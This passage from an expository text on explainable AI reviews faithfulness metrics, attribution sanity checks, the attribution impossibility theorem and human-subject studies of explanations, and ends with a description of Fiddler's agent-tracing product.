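In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and others who make important decisions should avoid the problem by using interpretable models, which people can understand without a separate explanation.

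The tests above give some support to this view. A lender that uses a short table of points can see exactly how many points an applicant lost on each factor, without relying on a second program that could get it wrong. When a model uses 652 features, a list of four leaves out many that could have affected the score.

A lender using a simple model still has choices to make. The better SHAP tools disagreed on more than a third of their features even for the logistic regression, whose coefficients can be read directly. One company considered only features with continuous values and a consistent direction of effect, which probably explains part of the difference. The lender must also choose whom to compare the applicant with.

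The usual reply to Rudin is that complex models predict better, so a lender that gives them up will reject more people who would have repaid and lend to more who will default. Blattner and colleagues' models give a rough idea of how large the difference is.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 44 | 80.2% |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 82.0% |
| Large neural network | 652 | 86.0% |
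| XGBoost | 652 | 87.1% |
| Six models from the companies | 20 to 1,306 | 84.4% to 87.1% |

XGBoost beat the logistic regression by 5.1 points. The complex models also generally had smaller disparities between racial groups. On data from other years, their AUC fell by 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the simple models.

But XGBoost also had almost 15 times as many features, so the 5.1 points do not measure the value of complexity alone. The small neural network used the same 44 features as the logistic regression and did worse, although the researchers had tuned the network only by trial and error.

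One of the companies' models used 20 features and a method designed to be easier to interpret. The report does not identify its score, but the lowest of the six scores was 84.4%, so it was at most 2.7 points behind XGBoost. The company kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether people could understand the model without a separate explanation.

Much less work went into developing these models than the ones lenders use, and the gap could be larger or smaller in practice. A lender can measure the gap on its own applicants if it puts as much work into the simple model as into the complex one.

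## Three faithfulness scores that rank explanations differently

In the lending study, when the model was a logistic regression, SHAP did better on one test and LIME did better on the other. General faithfulness scores can also rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, even when the model is simple enough to write out in full.

### How the scores work

Shanklin and colleagues compare three of these scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to an explanation that names a set of inputs, $R$, as important. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when a tester removes the named inputs and keeps the rest:

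$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's output, $x$ is the case, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the case without the named inputs. Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the tester keeps only the named inputs, written $x^{R}$:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing important inputs should lower the output. It also has low sufficiency, because those inputs should keep the output high on their own. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a more sufficient set of inputs has a lower score.

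Infidelity applies to attributions, written $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a change to the inputs, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. $\phi^{\top}I$ is the fall in output predicted from the attributions, and the square bracket is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. If removing an input means changing it from 1 to 0, the predicted fall is the sum of the removed inputs' attributions.

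Suppose a bank's fraud model has three yes/no inputs. A means that a payment comes from a new device, B that it comes from abroad, and C that it is unusually large. The model's output is

$$0.1+0.6\times\max(A,B)+0.2\times C$$

For a payment with all three warning signs, the output is 0.9. The table shows the scores for several explanations.

| Inputs named | Output with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
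|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the explanation names one input, A is better by sufficiency and C is better by comprehensiveness. Removing A has no effect because B is still there. The two scores still disagree if the explanation names two inputs. The best pair is A and C by sufficiency, but A and B by comprehensiveness.

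Infidelity could favour either of two sets of attributions, depending on which inputs the tester removes. The Shapley values, measured against a payment with no warning signs, are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Removing one input at a time gives single-removal values of 0, 0 and 0.2. If the tester removes one input at a time, infidelity is 0.06 for the Shapley values and 0 for the single-removal values. If she tries every combination of removals equally often, it is 0.05 for the Shapley values and 0.10 for the single-removal values.

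No three attributions would match the effect of every removal. Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output, so both attributions would have to be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 0.6.

Shanklin and colleagues built a four-input model on which each score ranks a different explanation first. The results below are rescaled so that the output being explained is 1.

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
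|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation in the top row lists exactly how far the output falls when the tester removes each input on its own. It has a perfect infidelity score but ranks last of the three on the other two scores.

### The same disagreement on a language task

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) found similar reversals in small decision models. Decision models are language models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. Delaunay compared four attribution methods and a random ranking of the words, using 100 texts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

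Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. The other methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, and a version of Kernel SHAP that measures changes in log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds version can help when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two alarming symptoms from a medical note lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

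The table shows results for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averaged over several different numbers of top-ranked words. For the insertion score, the tester starts with an empty text, adds words in order of importance, and averages the model's output along the way.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
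|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.746 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.774 |
| Kernel SHAP with log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.740 |
| Random ranking | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.493 |

Among the four real methods, comprehensiveness ranked the log-odds version of Kernel SHAP first and leave-one-out last, and insertion ranked them the other way around. Delaunay tried two tasks with two types of question each, and the best method by comprehensiveness was never the best by sufficiency.

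Many of these differences are small, and with 100 texts some could be due to chance. All four methods beat the random ranking by a wide margin on every score. In this test, the scores were good enough to reject a worthless explanation but not to choose among reasonable ones.

### What the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because the definition of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of inputs can be read as more than one claim about them. Naming A in the fraud example could mean that the output depends on A, which is false while B is present. It could also mean that A is enough to keep the output high, which is nearly true, since A alone gives 0.7.

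To make the requirement definite, a tester has to choose which altered cases to run through the model (the comparisons), which response counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table covers four of the eight.

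| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the named inputs | A larger fall in output is better | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The case with only the named inputs | A smaller fall in output is better | None needed |
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | A smaller squared error is better | Average |
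| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of inputs removed, all the same size | Actual fall paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for the disagreement. The first is that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. They reject this because all eight scores judge an explanation by the model's responses to altered cases. The second is that the scores are imperfect measurements of one quantity, like thermometers that give slightly different readings. They reject this because the scores define different quantities, and would still disagree if testers computed each one perfectly. The fraud example supports this second reason because its numbers are exact.

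On this view, the right score depends on what the explanation is for, and Shanklin and colleagues use credit notices to show how to choose one. In the fraud example, an analyst might want to know which single warning sign to check before clearing the payment. C is the useful answer, because ruling out A or B alone would change nothing. A manager who wants to know whether a new device is enough to cause a high score needs to know about A.

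Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### When removing inputs distorts the score

Other researchers think some scores are poor measures of faithfulness. Removing inputs can create strange cases, like Mase and colleagues' impossible patients, and the model's output may then fall even if the removed input was unimportant.

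Delaunay's results show this effect. A second version of the test replaced each removed word with a placeholder that the model had not seen in its original training. On the task in the table above, the random ranking's comprehensiveness rose from 0.195 to 0.297. Random words had not become more important, so the placeholder itself was probably lowering the output. Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584, which cut its lead over the random ranking from 0.46 to 0.29. The random ranking's score also rose on the other task and for both types of question.

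So a tester can choose a suitable score and still get a misleading number. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the effect of the replacement for a removed input may be part of what the tester wants to know in one setting and a source of error in another. For the fraud model, a payment without a foreign origin is an ordinary payment, so the model's response to it is informative. Testers rarely want to know how a model responds to a sentence full of placeholders.

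*Explainable AI needs formalization*, a 2026 paper, makes a different complaint, that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and some faithfulness scores treat a variable as important when it has no statistical link to the outcome but still helps a model predict it. For example, suppose a lender records each applicant's income last month and any one-off bonus included in it. The bonus alone doesn't predict default, but the model subtracts it from last month's income to find the applicant's regular income.

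The paper counts this as a fault, and it is one if the user wants to learn what is associated with default. But the model does use the bonus, so an explanation of the model's decision should mention it. The disagreement is about the purpose of the explanation, as Shanklin and colleagues would predict.

### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input until all the weights are random. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the model learned.

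In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That model has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Maps based on plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the model was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

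In the Integrated Gradients map for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the plus and minus signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The outline survives because the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero whatever the gradients are, so the shape of a white digit on a black background shows up even in the map of a random model. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake that map for a good explanation.

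This test would expose one of the problems with surrogates described earlier. If a vendor trains a surrogate only on actual outcomes, scrambling the lender's model would not change the surrogate's explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. It used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object when the model was trained and produced a visibly different map when its weights were random. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this modified test, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

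The 2018 results still show that Guided Backpropagation can be insensitive to the model, but not that it always is. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct, because a method can respond to every change in the weights and still give the wrong reasons. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule methods out.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

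The tests so far compare particular methods on particular models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit that applies to a whole class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when one input moves within a limited range around its current value. She might want to know, for example, whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. She sees only the attributions. The theorem has four conditions:

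- The method is complete, which is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values: the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average.
- The method is linear. Here, this means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
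- The model comes from a rich enough class. Whatever the behaviour inside the range, the class must include models that combine it with various straight-line segments outside. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any rule the user adopts for reading the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If she is deciding whether the output rises or falls, specificity is her chance of answering "rises" when it rises, and sensitivity is her chance of answering "falls" when it falls, both for the least favourable model in the class. The two chances can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss already reaches that total, with 0.5 for each, so she has no guarantee that using the attributions will be better than guessing.

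An invented example shows why. Three models predict default from credit use alone. The applicant uses 50% of their available credit, and the two borrowers in the baseline use 20% and 80%. Each model follows a straight line between the points in the table.

| Credit use | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 50% (applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
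| 55% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 80% (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average baseline score is 0.30, so any complete method attributes 0.10 to credit use in all three models. But if the applicant reduces her credit use to 45%, her score falls in Model 1, rises in Model 2 and stays the same in Model 3. The attribution can also change even if the model behaves the same way near her. For example, it would drop to zero if Model 1 gave the borrower with 80% credit use a score of 0.60.

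Completeness makes the attribution depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant. A rich class of models always includes some that behave differently near her but also differ elsewhere in ways that leave the attribution unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because the proof can use models that depend on only one input.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions, although both methods satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The applicant does score 0.10 above the baseline average, so the attribution of 0.10 is still correct in that sense.

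The theorem covers the worst case, and real models could do better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that for a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed individual inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting inputs that hardly mattered. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

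Attributions did better in the lending study, where changing the features with the largest positive SHAP values got more applicants approved than changing random features. The theorem allows for this, since a method can work well on a particular model, but a user has to check whether it does. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which the values alone could not establish.

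Most attribution methods give correct answers for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on the altered inputs the user cares about.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring correlated inputs as a group instead of separately. It argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it concerns complex models, and proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. In the fraud example, giving 0.6 to A and B as a group and 0.2 to C correctly predicts the effect of removing the group, C, or everything. These scores don't predict the effect of removing A alone, which the separate attributions got wrong.

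### Tests with a known answer

A tester can avoid some of these problems by designing a task where she knows what a faithful explanation should look like. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two text classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences no position, word or punctuation mark should rank as most important more often than chance.

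Kamp and colleagues measured how unevenly the top-ranked positions were spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Plain gradients had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so a method can depend on the model and still have its own strong position bias.

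Some methods also favoured certain symbols. On average, ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's, or the same amount, but more symbol bias. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the most biased. This fits the lending study, where the better tools agreed more. But low disagreement did not clearly identify the least biased method.

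Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the position bias. On sequences of varied punctuation marks, BERT's position bias was 0.44 for plain gradients and between 0.23 and 0.31 for the other methods, yet both scores were close to zero for every method, because removing parts of the input barely changes the output of a model that has learned nothing. A score of zero is very good for sufficiency but very bad for comprehensiveness, so the two scores also led to opposite conclusions about every method.

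Random labels are an extreme case. Kamp and colleagues also trained the classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly. They then put three sentences in every possible order and checked which one the explanations pointed to. For ModernBERT, on texts containing such statements, position bias was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with a version of SHAP. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence.

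These biases are unintentional, but as Sarpong and Commey note, people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

Delaunay had models classify routine medical notes by urgency and added a rule to their instructions, such as marking a note as urgent if it contained "velvet" or "cobalt". Delaunay kept only the cases in which the model followed the rule, so that it was clear which words had caused the decision. The table shows what share of those words each method ranked at the top, across four models.

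| Planted rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP with log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two, both present | 71% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three, all present | 64% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two required | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The "either of two" rule works like max(A, B) in the fraud example, so leave-one-out often misses a code word. Kernel SHAP finds both because it also removes them together.

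On the "either of two" rule, comprehensiveness was 0.46 for leave-one-out, 0.62 for LIME and 0.72 for both versions of Kernel SHAP, which matches their order in the table. The scores differed because Delaunay averaged comprehensiveness over several numbers of removed words. With only one word removed, it would have been near zero for either code word.

Each "either" or "any" row is based on only 28 results, and a planted code word is much easier to find than the many weak influences in a credit model. But a lender could run the same kind of test by adding a rule to a copy of its model, such as one that raises the predicted risk if either of two rare characteristics is present. It could then check whether its explanation tool identifies both characteristics for applicants who have both. If the tool failed, it would be hard to trust its explanations of the rest of the model, where the lender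 doesn't know the answer.

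## An experiment on whether more accurate explanations help people

Developers calculate faithfulness scores without asking anyone to use the explanations. Those who choose a tool for its high score assume that more accurate explanations help people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

Each participant looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The lines were time series, which are values recorded one after another, like a heart trace. Each had 200 points and went up and down at random. At a random place on each line, the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not tell by eye which one mattered. A coloured highlight,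 like the output of an attribution method, showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used.

The highlight only showed where to look, so participants had to work out the rule themselves. They completed 20 training trials, seeing the AI's classification after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback.

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. In one group, the highlight covered the added peak or valley completely. In the other three, they shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. At 70%, 21 of the 30 highlighted points were on it and nine were beside it. They added some noise to all the highlights to make them look like real attributions.

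| Share of the highlight in the right place | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with the 100% group, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower in the 70% group and 16.5 points lower in the 55% group. Both differences were statistically significant.

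The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 85% group did about 7 points worse, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15 points worse to 2 points better. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two more mistakes in 20 trials, would be large enough to matter. The interval includes both drops larger than that and no drop at all.

Participants' accuracy barely fell between the 70% and 55% groups, which Baer and colleagues interpret as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But the 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further. A steady decline that leveled off near 50% accuracy would look much the same.

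Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others did no better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

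Baer and colleagues could not tell why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. Some may not have understood what the highlight was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas and not the line underneath.

Every group saw highlights, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar task in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's decisions.

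### Why the researchers simulated the AI

Baer and colleagues generated the lines and their classes themselves, and presented the classes as an AI's decisions. With a real model, they would have had to estimate each explanation's accuracy, and the estimate would have depended on the faithfulness score and its settings. If people had then predicted badly, the cause could have been a bad explanation, a mistake by the model or a misleading score.

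The researchers built the lines themselves, so they could set the accuracy of the highlight exactly while keeping its appearance the same. Earlier studies had compared explanations from different methods, which also differed in how complex they looked. Many had used photographs, where people can often recognise the object without help, whereas nobody has useful intuitions about random wavy lines.

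This design sacrifices realism. The simulated AI used one simple rule, while a credit model may combine hundreds of features. Moving a highlight sideways is also a milder mistake than naming the wrong input, as a badly trained surrogate might. The 70% here refers to physical overlap and does not correspond to 70% on any faithfulness score, so a buyer can't use the results to decide what score is good enough.

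The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so an accurate explanation of its decisions was accurate about the lines too. A real model may have learned a bad rule. A faithful explanation would then show people that rule, but the experiment does not test whether they would notice that it is bad.

### Good predictions and wrong rules

Of the 23 people in the 100% group who predicted well, only 12 correctly described the rule. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since abstract shapes are hard to describe. Others may have learned a different rule that happened to work on these lines and could fail on new ones.

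In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 predictions right.

Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% group 40% agreed, and in the 55% group 37% did, although both of these groups did little better than guessing.

People's ratings correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In that 100% group, the correlations for the five rating questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 and came mainly from the people who predicted well. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. With about 50 people in each group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly ±0.3, so this result needs repeating.

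If this result holds up, user satisfaction is a poor way to judge an explanation product. A buyer usually doesn't know whether the explanations are correct, and users may be satisfied just because the explanations seem plausible. A survey can still show whether people find the screen easy to use. The buyer could test whether they understand the model by asking them to predict its output on new cases.

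### Data scientists and rearranged charts

Experts can also misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into a task and gave it to 11 other data scientists. The task used a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

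Six of the 11 worked with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read the curves directly. The other five used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees.

One of the problems imitated careless handling of missing data. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same type of government job under three names.

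On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content completely. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the other group, and rated the model about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for readiness.

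Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the scores on the chart for a single prediction, and 55% did not understand them at all. Experts on the EU's privacy law had similar trouble in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), where opinions of a SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". One expert thought customers could use such a chart to contest a decision without understanding it, because it would show them where to ask questions.

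The tools did help some of the data scientists, several of whom used the charts to spot the strange jump at 38 and argued against using the model. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deploying the model. Participants also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which fits Rudin's case for simpler models. Kaur and colleagues had no group working without a tool, so 2.5 problems out of six could still be an improvement.

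### Fraud analysts and recruiters

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) did include such a comparison. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online shop, 500 for each type of information in the table. The researchers measured how much revenue the shop would lose compared with perfect decisions, counting a missed fraud as more costly than a blocked customer. TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for decision trees.

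| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Details and the model's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 36% |

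The model's score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations slowed them down again and made them feel more confident, but did not improve their decisions. The differences in lost revenue were small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers showed explanations made of randomly chosen features, lost revenue was 9.0%, about the same as with real explanations.

The study tested only three analysts, who saw the different types of information in a fixed order. Even so, it shows how much the design of a test can matter. An earlier experiment with the same analysts found that explanations improved their accuracy, but it used an artificial mix in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and treated all mistakes as equally costly.

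Recruiters had a similar experience in a larger, more recent study. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) copied the design of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants and showed it to 410 human resources managers in Germany. Each manager saw the dashboard first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds of explanation. All three raised the managers' average ratings of the dashboard, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness.

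The managers also answered five factual questions about what the dashboard showed. Adding a list of the model's ranking criteria lowered their scores at every level of AI knowledge. Among managers with medium knowledge, the average fell from 2.68 correct answers to 2.20. A list of important features helped only those who rated their own knowledge as high, raising their average from 1.98 to 3.35. Kalff and Simbeck point out that this group had started unusually low, so some of the gain may be a return to normal.

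### Where explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from tasks in which people could check them by eye. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find faulty circuit boards in photographs. All of them saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected fault. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good boards and on faulty ones, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. Workers with the heatmap overruled 97% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 86% for the others, and took no longer.

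A worker who sees a highlighted spot can look at the board and check whether a component is missing. The heatmap is useful if it points to the fault, whether or not it accurately shows what the AI relied on. The fraud analysts may have gained less because, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, the model was picking up signals the analysts already knew. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and similarly concluded that an explanation's value depends on how much it adds to what people can do without it.

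Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but only because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct predictions. They overruled 51% of its wrong predictions when they saw heatmaps and 58% when they didn't.

The format of an explanation can make this problem worse. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This was partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning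 (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Other radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw only one diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases.

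Few researchers test for this danger directly. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only six of 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made decisions safer. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one study that found harm, clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it give a wrong answer. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent overreliance, such as contrasting arguments about the diagnosis.

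## Fiddler's traces of AI agents

The studies above tested explanations of single outputs. Companies also want explanations of AI agents, which can take dozens of steps before they refund a customer or send an email. On 3 November 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Fiddler, whose newer product records those steps. CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, which the Wall Street Journal put at $400 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9bn amid turbulent threat environment*.

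CrowdStrike (2026) calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and says that it explains why agents acted. A flight recorder only stores what happened on an aircraft, and investigators have to work out why it crashed. CrowdStrike credits Fiddler's tracing with showing why agents acted, but a trace is also a kind of record.

CrowdStrike plans to sell the product as Falcon Observe. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) reports that the company expects to complete the purchase in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. The deal had apparently not closed by early December, when a CrowdStrike press release still listed the closing as a future event.

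### From application to span

Fiddler's *Agentic Observability*, a guide for new customers, explains how to set up the recording. Developers add instrumentation, which is code that reports each of the agent's steps as it happens. Fiddler supplies libraries that do this automatically for agents built with the LangGraph or Strands toolkits. For other agents, developers write the instrumentation themselves with OpenTelemetry, whose standard all of Fiddler's agent tools follow. The traces appear in Fiddler within a minute or two.

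The record has several levels. For example, a shop's customer-service program is an application, and one conversation with a customer is a session. Each request in the session produces a trace made up of spans. The trace also identifies the agent that took each step, because one agent can hand work to another. A second Fiddler guide titled *Agentic Observability* describes how an engineer looks for a fault by selecting a conversation, opening a trace and clicking on a span.

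Every span includes its duration, and the rest depends on the step:

- For a call to a language model, Fiddler records the model's name and settings, the whole prompt, the output and the number of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers usually charge).
- For a tool call, it records the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the result.
- For a step that fails, it records the error message and what the agent was doing at the time.

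This record can have gaps, like the prediction logs described earlier. Fiddler suggests sampling to customers who want to reduce the extra load on their systems, and requests outside the sample are not recorded. Fiddler also limits the size of spans by default, so a very long document might not fit in one.

Other products record much the same data. Langfuse, an open-source competitor, also groups steps into traces and traces into sessions. Dynatrace, a general monitoring product, combines logs with data about applications and infrastructure to find the causes of outages, according to its partner CrowdStrike (2026). This helps engineers discover that a server was down, but an agent can also fail while every server is working.

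Neither of Fiddler's two guides mentions an attribution method for agents. The Shapley values and Integrated Gradients described earlier are for its predictive models.

### Evaluator scores

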